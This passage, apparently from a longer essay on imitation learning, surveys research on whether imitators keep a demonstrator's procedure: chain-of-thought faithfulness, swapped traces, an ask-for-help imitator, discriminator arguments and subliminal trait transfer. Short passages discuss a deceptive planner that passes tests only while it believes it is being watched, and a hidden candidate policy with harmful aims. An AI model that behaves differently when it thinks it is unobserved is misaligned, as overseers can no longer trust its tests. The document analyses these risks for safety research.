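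An experiment on CoinRun could test some of this directly. One demonstrator would always run to the right-hand end of the level, and another would always fetch the coin. Their records would be identical in levels where the coin is at that end, so imitators trained only on those levels could not differ because of the demonstrator. The experimenter would add a small share of levels with the coin elsewhere, vary that share, and train identical networks on each demonstrator's records. Testing the networks on new kinds of level would show how many of the added examples an imitator needs before it extends the rule of running right to those levels, and whether it needs more or fewer to extend the pursuit of the coin.

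## Training on the demonstrator's reasoning as well as its actions

Suppose the courier writes down her two predicted times before each trip. On a day with a short jam, her log reads "north 13, south 14, go north" instead of just "north". A written record of intermediate steps like this is called a trace. Training the imitator on traces eliminates many of the rules that matched the courier's choices. For example, the rule with a stored difference of four minutes can pick the right bridge, but it contains no travel time for either route, so it can't output 13 and 14.

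Training on traces doesn't remove the underlying problem, though, because a trace is only more behaviour. The loss now scores the words as well as the choice, but it still doesn't depend on how the model produces them. The clerk, for example, could add two columns of predicted times to his table. So it is an empirical question whether models trained on traces use the steps they write to make their choices.

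### Procedure cloning

Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, copied a program that finds its way through mazes by breadth-first search. The search spreads outward from the agent's position until it meets the goal, then traces the route back. Their method, procedure cloning, works as follows:

1. Each time the search spreads, the developer saves a snapshot of the whole grid. It marks the squares the search has reached, the move that reached each one, and the squares on the route back.
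2. The developer trains a network to predict each snapshot from the previous one.
3. In a new maze, the network starts from the bare map and predicts one snapshot after another until the agent's own square appears on the route back. The agent then makes the move marked on that square.

If $s$ is the map, $x_1, \ldots, x_L$ are the snapshots, $x_0 = s$ and $a$ is the action, the model gives the whole record the probability

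$$p(a, x_1, \ldots, x_L \mid s) = p(a \mid x_L) \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(x_\ell \mid x_{\ell-1})$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this product, so it has a term for each snapshot and one for the action. The behavioural cloning loss has only an action term, $-\log p(a \mid s)$.

Procedure cloning avoids two obstacles that can stop an ordinary clone from learning to search. First, a network with a fixed number of layers can't compute enough search steps for a large maze, but a network trained by procedure cloning can repeat its prediction as often as the maze requires. Second, the model trained on the star-shaped maps had to learn eight backward steps at once before its first choice improved. Procedure cloning gives every step its own target, and each step is easy to learn because the search can only spread to neighbouring squares.

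Yang and colleagues trained on at most 40 mazes and tested on 10 new ones. Procedure cloning reached the goal in every test. Behavioural cloning never reached it in the larger test mazes (32 by 32 squares), although it almost always did in the mazes it had trained on. The researchers also trained a clone to predict the snapshots as a side task, without making its action depend on them. This helped in smaller mazes but not in the larger ones, so learning about the search wasn't enough unless the network also derived its action from it.

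It is hard to deny that this imitator searches. In the formula, the action depends only on the last snapshot, so the model can choose a move only through the steps it has predicted. But the researchers built in much of the procedure by choosing what to record and when to stop.

In the other procedure cloning experiments, the traces contained less of the demonstrator's procedure. One task was to sweep particles into bowls with two robot arms, and the trace was only the position that the demonstrator's script was steering towards. Procedure cloning got 83.9% of the particles into the bowls, compared with 78.2% for the best earlier method. In a set of simplified Atari games, the demonstrator was a search that simulated many possible continuations. The trace kept only the best continuation, written backwards from the position it led to. A model can learn from this to predict a good future position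 and work back to the present one without comparing alternatives.

That model still scored higher than the behavioural clones in every game. It also did well when the game sometimes repeated the previous move, a change that made the search perform poorly. This robustness is useful to a developer, but a model that does well where its demonstrator does poorly is probably not running the demonstrator's procedure.

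### Writing out a search

A language model can write out a search as text. In *Beyond A\** (2024), Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained transformers on the steps of A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. For each square it discovers, A\* adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance left, and it explores the square with the lowest total first. The training text contains a trace of this search, followed by the solution. The trace has an entry for each square the algorithm discovers and another for each square it finishes exploring. Each entry gives the square's coordinates and both distances.

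Some of the models were trained on traces and solutions, and others on solutions alone. On more than 90% of the test mazes, the models trained on traces generated sequences thousands of tokens long without an error. The models trained on solutions alone did much worse with 100,000 training examples or fewer, even when they had many more weights and generated much shorter outputs. They matched the worst of the trace-trained models only when the training set was large.

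The difference was smaller on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Among models with 45 million weights, the one trained on traces found the best solution to 90.8% of new puzzles, compared with 86.8% for the one trained on solutions alone. A solution-only model with 757 million weights reached 92.2%. So a model can solve most of these puzzles without writing out a search, and we can't tell from a high score which kind of training it had.

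Lehnert and colleagues then deliberately changed the procedure. They had the small model write 32 attempts at each training puzzle, kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal solution, and trained the model on those. After three rounds, the resulting model, Searchformer, solved 93.7% of the puzzles optimally and took 26.8% fewer search steps than A\*. They say it "no longer imitates" A\*. Selecting traces by length and success had replaced A\*'s search with a different one, although the traces used the same vocabulary.

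*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on search traces that included failures. The task was Countdown, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 3, 5, 7 and 8 make 37, because 7 − 3 = 4, 4 × 8 = 32 and 32 + 5 = 37. Twelve search programs produced 500,000 traces with dead ends and backtracking, and only 57% of them reached the target. A second model learned from the correct solution to each of the same problems.

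The model trained on searches solved 51.27% of new problems. The model trained on solutions solved only 25.73%, even though it had seen far more correct answers. The model trained on searches also had to calculate the result of each operation itself, which the search programs did with a calculator, and it made about two arithmetic errors per trace.

To check whether the model had adopted the strategy of one of its twelve demonstrator programs, Gandhi and colleagues measured the fraction of the positions it visited that each program would also have visited. The overlap ranged from 0.27 to 0.57, so the model hadn't settled on any one program's strategy. It may have blended the strategies or switched between them from one problem to the next, since either would produce a moderate overlap with each program. An AI that imitates many demonstrators has no single procedure to preserve, even when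 every demonstrator shows its steps.

### Steps the answer doesn't depend on

When a language model writes steps $x_1, \ldots, x_L$ before an answer $a$, the answer's probability is $p(a \mid x_1, \ldots, x_L, s)$, so it can depend directly on the question $s$, whereas the action in the maze depended only on $x_L$. The model could therefore work out the answer from the question without using the steps.

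In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, reworded the reasoning, or replaced it with rows of dots. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is missing or wrong, it probably didn't depend on that reasoning.

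The written reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the model wasn't hiding information in its choice of words. Putting dots in place of the reasoning didn't improve accuracy. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their written reasoning.

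A simple explanation is that models use written steps when they can't get the answer without them. Consistent with this, *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports that answers to knowledge questions depended more on the written steps in languages with less training text available. Lanham and colleagues tested an assistant that had also been trained with rewards, so their percentages don't measure how often a pure imitator would ignore its steps.

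### Right answers after irrelevant steps

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch, using only imitation, on A\* traces for 30-by-30 mazes. They then wrote a program to check every step of the traces the models produced. The program rejected a trace if it entered a wall, jumped to a square that wasn't adjacent, or ended in a different route from the model's answer.

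They also trained a model on swapped traces. Each maze came with its own correct solution but with the search trace of a different maze. The three kinds of training gave these results on new mazes of the kind used in training:

| Training data | Correct solutions | Valid traces among correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | – |
| Correct traces and solutions | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Swapped traces and solutions | 83.3% | 0% |

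The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search, yet it solved slightly more mazes than the model trained on correct traces. On caves unlike the training mazes, it solved 11.7% and the other model solved none. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a second pair of models on mazes with randomly scattered walls. On the same caves, the model trained on swapped traces solved 95.4% and the one trained on correct traces solved 62.1%.

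So training on a planner's steps can improve an imitator's choices without teaching it the planner's procedure. Adding traces raised accuracy from 10% to 80%, but irrelevant traces produced the same rise, so the improvement doesn't show that the model learned to search as A\* does.

The swapped traces must have helped in some other way. Writing thousands of tokens may let the network do more internal computation on the maze, even while the text it writes is about something else. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites a proof that even blank tokens can serve as extra scratch space. Lanham's dots gave no benefit, but that model had never trained with them, whereas this one had half a million examples from which to learn to use the space. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the extra tokens bring the problem closer to the model's training data.

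These results don't show that a model trained on *correct* traces doesn't rely on them. Valmeekam and colleagues checked whether the traces were valid, but in these experiments they didn't edit a step to see whether the answer changed. They also counted a whole trace as invalid if one operation in thousands was illegal, but a person who makes a slip in a long calculation and still gets the right answer may well have relied on the rest of it.

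One of their own findings suggests that models do use correct traces. Accuracy fell when only some of the traces were swapped, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. But the same pattern would appear if a model relies on its trace when traces are usually right, answers without using it when traces are always irrelevant, and does badly when it can't distinguish which kind it is writing.

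The connection between steps and answers was weakest on unfamiliar problems. On mazes that required longer searches than any in training, the model solved only 16.2%, and barely half of those solutions followed a valid trace. Rewarding correct solutions could also weaken the connection. On mazes with randomly scattered walls, it raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces of such mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the model from the table, that share stayed at about 98%.

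Valmeekam and colleagues say that written steps can have a meaning people understand, but don't have to. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly describes the steps as an important part of the process leading to the answer, but not a faithful explanation of it.

### Training the steps away

A model can also keep the benefit of written steps after it stops writing them. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained a model to write out long multiplication. To multiply 12 by 34, for example, it wrote 48 + 360 before the answer, 408. They then deleted a few tokens from the start of the written steps, trained the model some more, and repeated this until the model had to answer without writing any steps.

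GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million weights, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way with 99% accuracy. It scored 0% if it never trained on the written steps. The larger Mistral 7B solved 68% of school mathematics problems when it wrote out the steps, 51% after Deng and colleagues had trained the steps away, and 38% if it had never trained on them. Mistral therefore kept some of the benefit of the steps after it stopped writing them. For eleven-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small still needed to write out some of the steps.

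The answers alone don't show whether such a model still multiplies in steps or has learned something else. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal workings of a small model trained in the same way on four-digit numbers. That model got every product right, while a model of the same design trained only on questions and answers got fewer than 1% right.

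Each digit of a product depends on several smaller products and a carry. For 12 × 34, the units digit is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens digit comes from 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives 0 and carries 1. The hundreds digit is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. In general, the digit in place $k$ of $a \times b$ is

$$c_k = \Big(\sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}\Big) \bmod 10$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are digits of the two numbers and $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the previous place.

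Bai and colleagues found that the first layer of the successful model combined pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions in the text. The second layer then retrieved the products needed for each digit of the answer. A probe also recovered the sum inside the brackets much more accurately from this model's activations than from the failed model's. The successful model therefore still computes much of what the written working contained, but in a different arrangement that suits its two layers.

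The failed model learned the first digits and the last one, then stopped improving on the middle ones, which depend on the most products. Bai and colleagues trained a model with an added signal that rewarded it for representing the running sum, and it learned to multiply perfectly without seeing any written working. This fits the results with mazes and star-shaped maps, where the difficulty was getting the model to learn the intermediate steps.

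An imitator that writes no reasoning steps may therefore have kept more of its demonstrator's procedure than one that does. The multiplication model writes no steps but computes partial products internally, while the model trained on swapped traces writes a long A\* search unrelated to its maze. However, multiplication always takes the same steps, whereas the length of a search can vary with the problem. None of these studies trained a model to stop writing out a search of varying length, and a network with a fixed number of layers may not be able to carry one out internally.

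### Moral reasons before and after a choice

Written reasons are especially tempting evidence of whether a model is consequentialist or follows rules, because people state their moral principles in words. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) gave a range of language models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. In each one, the model had to choose which of two groups to save, such as one doctor or five criminals. Sometimes it reasoned before choosing, and sometimes it chose first and then explained.

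Another language model sorted the reasons into sixteen types. "Save the most lives" and "save those with the most years ahead" counted as consequentialist, and "treat everyone equally" and "protect the vulnerable" as deontological. Samway and colleagues subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones, which gives 1 if all the reasons are consequentialist and −1 if none are.

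The average was 0.052 (about 53% consequentialist reasons) when models reasoned before choosing and 0.230 (about 62%) when they explained their choice afterwards. According to the paper's abstract, reasoning before a choice tends to favour deontological principles, but an average of 0.052 is close to an even split. The topic sometimes mattered more than the timing. Reasoning before the choice scored 0.364 when the groups differed in age and −0.143 when they differed in gender.

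The choices changed too. When the groups differed in size, models that reasoned first saved 79% of the extra lives they could have saved, compared with 64% for models that chose first. The models that chose first gave more consequentialist reasons even though their choices saved fewer people, so someone who read only the explanations would have misjudged which condition produced more consequentialist choices.

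Asking a model to reason before it chooses evidently affects its choice, but this doesn't establish that the particular reasons it writes cause the change. Samway and colleagues found that reasons written before the choice were better predictors of how many lives a model saved than reasons written afterward. They suggest that the later explanations may justify choices made on other grounds, but say they can't establish causality.

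Even a reason that affects the choice may not show how the model decides. A model that writes "five lives outweigh one" might be predicting what each action will lead to, or it might have learned to write this sentence whenever one group is larger. A model that writes "protect the vulnerable" might be applying a rule or ranking outcomes by what happens to children. Human writing is full of moral justifications, so an imitator can learn which justification usually accompanies which choice without learning how anyone arrived at either. The moral reasons a model gives are therefore weak evidence of how it decides, unless someone has tested whether changing the reason changes the choice.

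### What a human trace leaves out

The A\* algorithm generates its own traces by printing each operation as it carries it out. Human demonstrators produce no such record. Yang and colleagues suggest asking them to explain the thinking that led to a decision, but people have to compose their explanations and can include only what they noticed and remember.

The courier could report that she expected 13 minutes by one bridge and 14 by the other, but she probably couldn't say how she made those estimates or list the routes that never occurred to her. On some mornings she may go north out of habit and write "north is quicker" because it sounds like a good reason. A model trained on her log would then learn the habit along with a forecast that played no part in her choice. The pharmacist might write "no signature, so I refused" and not mention that she had first checked that the patient could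 safely wait. This would make her look like a stricter rule-follower than she is, and an imitator that actually acted on that reasoning would also refuse a patient who couldn't wait.

Gandhi and colleagues point out that the data for training language models mostly shows the outcome of a decision and not the process behind it. Their own traces were also incomplete, because they deliberately left out the scores that the search programs used to decide which option to try next. The model therefore had to find its own way of judging which options looked promising.

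Whatever the trace contains, a developer can test whether the imitator acts on it. For the courier's imitator, the test has to cover both the link from the traffic report to the written times and the link from the written times to the choice of bridge:

- **Edit a written time and leave the traffic report alone.** If the model has written "north 13, south 14", the developer changes 13 to 16. A model that chooses by its written times should now go south.
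- **Edit the traffic report and leave the written times alone.** A model that relies only on its written times should make the same choice as before. If it switches bridges, it has another way of reaching its answer.
- **Edit the traffic report and let the model write new times.** The times should change by the right amount, including for kinds of traffic that never appeared in the logs. Otherwise the model may obey its written times but take them from a stored pattern instead of a forecast.

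A model might correct an edited number in a later step, which would make the edit seem to have no effect. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) deals with this by deleting everything after the altered step, and also examines the model's internal states. The developer should also train a second model on swapped traces. If the second model chooses just as well, the first model's accuracy is not evidence that the content of the traces helped. If a model doesn't write out its reasoning, the developer can use activation patching to make similar edits to the intermediate results inside the network.

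The same edits could test whether the model's choice depends on a rule or on the outcome the rule protects. Suppose the pharmacist's imitator writes "signed, safe dose, hand over". The developer changes "signed" to "unsigned" in one copy of this reasoning and "safe" to "dangerous" in another, then has the model choose an action after each. If only the first edit makes the model refuse, its choice depends on the rule requiring a signature. If only the second does, its choice depends on the predicted harm.

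## Conditions under which imitation preserves behaviour or procedure

Edits like these can show how a trained imitator decides. A developer may also want to design the training so that the imitator keeps the demonstrator's behaviour, procedure or goals. Several conditions help, but most only preserve her behaviour or make the imitator more likely to use her procedure.

### Records in which the outcomes vary

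Suppose the north bridge jams only when it rains, so the courier goes north on dry days and south on wet ones. A model that goes south whenever it rains would match a hundred thousand of her logged trips, because the rain and the delay always occur together.

To separate them, the developer has to change an outcome himself. He could close a lane of the north bridge on days picked at random. On a dry day with a closed lane, the courier goes south and the model that uses rain as its cue goes north. Picking the days at random ensures that the added delay isn't linked to anything else the model could use as a cue, including cues the developer hasn't thought of.

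Interventions like this preserve the courier's behaviour over the range of delays he tries. They also rule out procedures that ignore delays, but not the clerk's lookup table.

Changing a demonstrator's circumstances can help distinguish between her possible goals. A model that aims to save fuel will match a courier who takes the quicker road for as long as that road also uses less fuel. To separate saving fuel from saving time, the developer could lend the courier a van that burns more fuel on the quicker road. If she still takes that road, saving fuel isn't her main aim.

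### The same information

An imitator can't respond to something it can't detect. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) gives the example of an imitator with no access to the speed limit. Suppose half the roads have a limit of 30 and half have a limit of 50, the roads look alike on camera, and the driver always travels at exactly the limit. A model that can't see the limit reaches its lowest loss by giving each speed a probability of one half, however many records it trains on. It then drives at each speed as often overall as the driver does, but it breaks the limit on a quarter of the roads.

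*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who hears car horns, while the records contain only video. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) provides a test for such cases. The developer draws a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects, and the test determines from the diagram whether imitation is feasible with the imitator's inputs. If imitation fails this test, it may still be possible when the developer also uses the data in the records.

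A substitute cue can sometimes preserve the driver's behaviour. If she brakes when she hears a horn, and the car in front nearly always brakes then too, the imitator can respond to that car's brake lights instead. It will nearly always brake when she does, but for a different reason, and it will fail to brake when a horn sounds and no car is in front.

Extra information can also be harmful, as it was for the driving model that learned to rely on the dashboard light. "The same information" therefore has to mean neither more nor less than the demonstrator had.

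### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

A developer's records will leave out some situations, however carefully they are collected. Cohen and colleagues deal with this by having the imitator ask the demonstrator for help while it works. Most earlier guarantees assume that the environment restarts after a failure, as when a simulated driver gets a new car after each crash. Cohen and colleagues' result covers environments that never restart, such as a sales job in which a representative who offends a client can't begin the relationship again.

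Their imitator works as follows:

1. It begins with a list of candidate policies, any of which might be the demonstrator's. Each candidate has a weight, which is the probability that it is the right one, and the weights add up to one. The list can be infinite. For example, it could contain every program that runs in linear time, with larger weights for shorter programs.
2. Each time the demonstrator acts, the imitator increases the weights of the candidates that predicted the action well and reduces the others.
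3. It ranks the candidates by weight and takes only some of them seriously. A candidate qualifies if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the candidates above it. The developer chooses $\alpha$, which is a very small number.
4. For each possible action, the imitator finds the *lowest* probability that any qualifying candidate gives it, and takes the action with that probability. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, it lets the demonstrator choose.

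Suppose two candidates qualify. One gives the north bridge a probability of 0.9 and the south bridge 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator goes north with probability 0.6, goes south with probability 0.1, and asks the courier with the remaining probability of 0.3, which would be zero if the candidates agreed.

Taking the lowest probability limits how often the imitator does anything the demonstrator would rarely do. Let $m(a)$ be the lowest probability for action $a$, $q$ the probability of asking, and $\pi_D(a)$ the demonstrator's true probability of taking $a$ in this situation. If the true policy qualifies, then $m(a)$ can't exceed $\pi_D(a)$. Adding the cases in which the imitator asks and the demonstrator picks $a$ gives a total probability of

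$$m(a) + q\,\pi_D(a) \le (1+q)\,\pi_D(a)$$

If the courier would use the private lane once in 10,000 trips and $q$ is 0.3, the van uses it at most 1.3 times in 10,000. If she would never use it, the van never uses it either.

Cohen and colleagues then prove results about the imitator's whole history. Write $w$ for the weight that the true policy had at the start, and $|A|$ for the number of possible actions. The true policy always qualifies with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. The expected sum of $q^3$ over all time steps is at most

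$$s = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

so the imitator may keep asking forever, but less and less often. The main theorem concerns an event $B$ within the first $t$ steps, such as a serious accident, that would happen with probability $p$ if the demonstrator always acted. The probability that $B$ happens with the imitator in charge, and that the true policy always qualifies, is at most

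$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\log\log\left(1 + \dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

This bound approaches zero as $p$ does, but slowly, because $p$ appears only inside logarithms. If the accident becomes a million times rarer under the demonstrator, the first logarithm grows by only about 14. The theorem also requires an action to have the same effects whether the imitator or the demonstrator chooses it.

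The guarantees are very loose for realistic numbers. With two actions, $w = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the limit $s$ is about 500 billion, so the imitator could ask for help at every step for the first 500 billion steps without violating it. The method did much better than this in a simulation by Cohen and colleagues. The demonstrator worked for a travel agency and sent restaurant preferences for three fussy clients, who would quit if their recommendations clearly stopped suiting them. The imitator started with about half a million candidates. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client quit, and the imitator asked for help 487 times per run on average, or on about 4% of the occasions when a client needed a restaurant.

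All of this assumes that the true policy is among the candidates. Suppose the courier takes account of roadworks but every candidate ignores them. When roadworks appear, the candidates can all agree on the wrong bridge, so the imitator doesn't ask for help. Cohen and colleagues say that any computational model of a real demonstrator will be somewhat inaccurate, and they call this assumption one of the main weaknesses of their results. They cite experiments in which several trained imitators serve as the candidates and the system asks for help when they disagree. This made the system more robust in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

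Even if the assumption holds, the theorem doesn't determine the imitator's procedure. A candidate is a policy, so a courier who forecasts travel times and a lookup table that gives the same answers count as one candidate. The imitator also decides differently from the courier, because it compares several models of her and takes the lowest probabilities.

The theorem can protect people from a planner with bad goals without identifying it. The forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which announced the paper, claims that the method limits what such a planner could accomplish inside the imitator. Suppose one candidate predicts the courier perfectly until a certain day and then gives 99% to driving into the river. The true policy gives that action zero, so the lowest probability among the candidates is zero. The bad candidate can make the imitator ask more often, but it can't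 make any action more than $(1+q)$ times as likely as it would be for the courier. The planner still exists and has the same goal, so a developer who later ran that candidate by itself would have no protection.

### Imitators that pass for the demonstrator

Another argument for the safety of imitation uses a discriminator, a model that tries to tell the imitator's actions from the demonstrator's. Generative adversarial networks train an imitator by rewarding it for fooling a discriminator. According to the argument, if the demonstrator is safe and no discriminator can tell the imitator from the demonstrator, the imitator is safe too, because any dangerous act would have let a discriminator identify it. Cohen and Hutter's argument about extinction takes a similar form.

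The argument is correct for events that the discriminator can check. Suppose it is given equal numbers of trips by the courier and her imitator, and can name the right driver at most 50.5% of the time. Then the courier's and the imitator's probabilities of trespassing, or of doing anything else it can check, differ by at most one percentage point. If the difference were larger, the discriminator could exceed 50.5% by checking only for trespasses.

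An imitator can still differ from the courier in an important way when a discriminator's accuracy is within one percentage point of chance. If the courier never drives into the river and the imitator does so once in a thousand trips, a discriminator that checks for this will be right only 50.05% of the time. Cohen and colleagues' method is stricter because it rules out an act that the true policy would never perform.

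The test also applies only to the situations it includes. The forum post *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* says that a faithful imitator has to act as the person would in new circumstances and over long periods, and calls this nontrivial.

A more basic gap is that the discriminator sees only outputs. So the clerk's table passes in every case it covers, and a deceptive planner passes for as long as it believes the test is running. If the courier tosses a coin whenever the bridges are equally quick, an imitator could instead use a formula that turns the date into a random-looking choice. An ordinary discriminator wouldn't notice the difference, but a thief who learned the formula could predict which bridge the van would take.

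Defenders of the argument suggest giving the discriminator access to the imitator's internal states. They reason that recognising a bad plan should be no harder than making one, so a discriminator at least as capable as the imitator could catch bad plans. But nobody has a recording of the courier's brain to compare with the network's activations, so the discriminator would have to judge whether a plan is bad, which is a different test from whether it is the courier's.

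### Enough capacity and enough steps

A network can't copy behaviour it can't compute. If the courier's search takes more steps than the network has layers, and the network doesn't find a faster method, it will sometimes choose differently from her, even if its training records are perfect. Enough weights and steps make it *possible* for the network to match her behaviour, and perhaps also to follow her procedure.

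That possibility isn't always realised. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) studied distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher network's full output probabilities instead of only its choices. In several experiments, the student had the same design as the teacher, so the teacher's weights would have been a perfect solution.

Distillation worked as expected for a small network that recognised handwritten digits. With enough training images, the student chose the same label as the teacher on more than 99% of new images. With larger networks that sorted photographs into 100 classes, the student and teacher agreed on less than 80% of new images, even after the researchers added many artificial training images. Students of a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much, so much of the agreement came from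 both networks being right.

The students didn't match their teachers even on the images used for training. In a simplified experiment, agreement on those images was about 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. To find out why, Stanton and colleagues started the student at a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. Training still led to a poor match when the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, but agreement was nearly 100% when they made up 37.5%. A good solution therefore existed, but gradient descent couldn't reach it when the student started too far from the teacher's weights.

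*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that student models never fully agreed with their teachers. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how well language models performed and how closely they agreed with their teachers, so a developer can't judge from a student's performance how faithfully it copies its teacher. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments, students sometimes classified images more accurately than their teachers, which required giving different answers on some images.

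### A learner that favours the right kind of procedure

When several procedures fit the records, the learner's bias determines which one it learns. A learner that represents forecasts more easily than lists of rules would be more likely to copy the courier's comparison of travel times. Without that bias, it may learn the rule "go north" instead.

No single bias suits every demonstrator, though. The learner that favours forecasts would be a poor choice for the pharmacist, because it would tend to model her refusals as responses to predicted harm instead of to the missing signature. A developer therefore needs to know something about how the demonstrator decides before choosing the learner, and the records may not show this.

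In Cohen and colleagues' method, the bias is the initial weight $w$ of the true policy. If the developer chooses a suitable $\alpha$, a small $w$ doesn't make the imitator settle on the wrong behaviour, but it can make the imitator ask far more questions. If the developer reduces $\alpha$ in proportion to $w$, a tenfold smaller $w$ raises the theorem's limit on asking by a factor of about 10,000. An ordinary network can't ask for help, so its bias directly affects its behaviour in new situations.

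### Traits that pass through unrelated data

If the demonstrator is itself a neural network, the developer can give the imitator the same initial weights. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that this can transmit traits which the training data don't appear to contain. They called the effect subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the experiment as follows:

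1. The experimenters give a teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats.
2. They ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as continuations of lists of numbers.
3. They train a student model on the teacher's answers.
4. They ask the student about topics related to the trait, and it often turns out to love cats too.

Starting from the same weights could explain why a student that imitates a teacher's digits also picks up the teacher's love of cats. Suppose increasing one weight makes a model more likely both to praise cats and to write the digit 7. Training the teacher to love cats increases that weight, so the teacher also writes more sevens. A student with the same initial weights learns to write more sevens partly by increasing the same weight, so it starts to praise cats too. In a student that started from other weights, the number of sevens might depend on weights that have nothing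 to do with cats.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, analyse the same one-step case, and a simplified version of the argument is short. Let $\Delta_T$ be a small change that training has made to the teacher's weights, and let $J$ be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output the student will copy. The teacher's outputs have then shifted by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ towards those outputs, its weights change by

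$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

and therefore

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's change never points away from the teacher's change, $\Delta_T$. If $\Delta_T$ came from a gradient step on some task, such as praising cats, then to a first approximation the student's loss on that task falls or stays the same, whatever the copied outputs are about.

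*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated one of Cloud's experiments with networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using only the ten. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match its three extra outputs on images of random noise. Although the student never saw a digit during training, it recognised 55% of them on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

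The researchers then removed from each training step the part that would also have improved digit recognition. The student's accuracy fell to 10%, but it learned to match the three extra outputs about as well as before. So two students that started from the same weights and copied the same outputs about equally closely could differ completely in an ability those outputs didn't test.

The theorem covers only one small step from a shared start. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats it as a local result that guarantees nothing about later steps, when the teacher has moved far from that start. Kitkana and Arora found that the two directions of change still agreed on about 78% of steps during longer training. The agreement was very slight but enough to produce the effect.

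Whether the student needs the teacher's initial weights is less clear. Li and colleagues found that the student did need them in networks like Kitkana and Arora's. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer between small language models that differed in initial weights, training data, size and design. When students learned from the teacher's number lists, this transfer was usually much weaker than transfer between matching models. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of the students named the teacher's favourite animal with a higher probability than any student in the comparison group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. With different initial weights and a different order of training data, 19% did so, with a median increase among them of 0.8 points.

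Some of the signal in the number lists was also less hidden than it seemed. Tang and colleagues generated lists that copied only how often the teacher used each number. These lists kept 40–92% of the effect in the Pythia models, but only 5–36% in another family of models.

The effect also depends on how developers train and test the student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found it only when researchers trained a small set of added weights with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Tang and colleagues found it without either condition. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect weakened or disappeared when the model's standing instructions changed between training and testing. This makes the trait unlike a stable goal, which would persist through such a change.

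None of these experiments tested whether a student inherits its teacher's decision procedure. A shared start might make that more likely, because it gives both networks similar internal parts to build on. But when Stanton and colleagues also started students from their teacher's *initial* weights, agreement on new images was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% for random starts, although the internal activations were slightly more similar. The teachers' weights had probably moved too far from their initial values for the theorem to apply. A human demonstrator has no initial weights to share, so this condition can be met only when one network imitates another.

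### Intermediate steps

Records of the demonstrator's intermediate steps best preserve her procedure when the imitator can reach an action only through those steps, as in procedure cloning. Otherwise the steps may be unrelated to the choice, as with the swapped traces.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether examining everything a network computes would identify a single procedure. It used networks small enough to check every possibility. One computed XOR, which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network can do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

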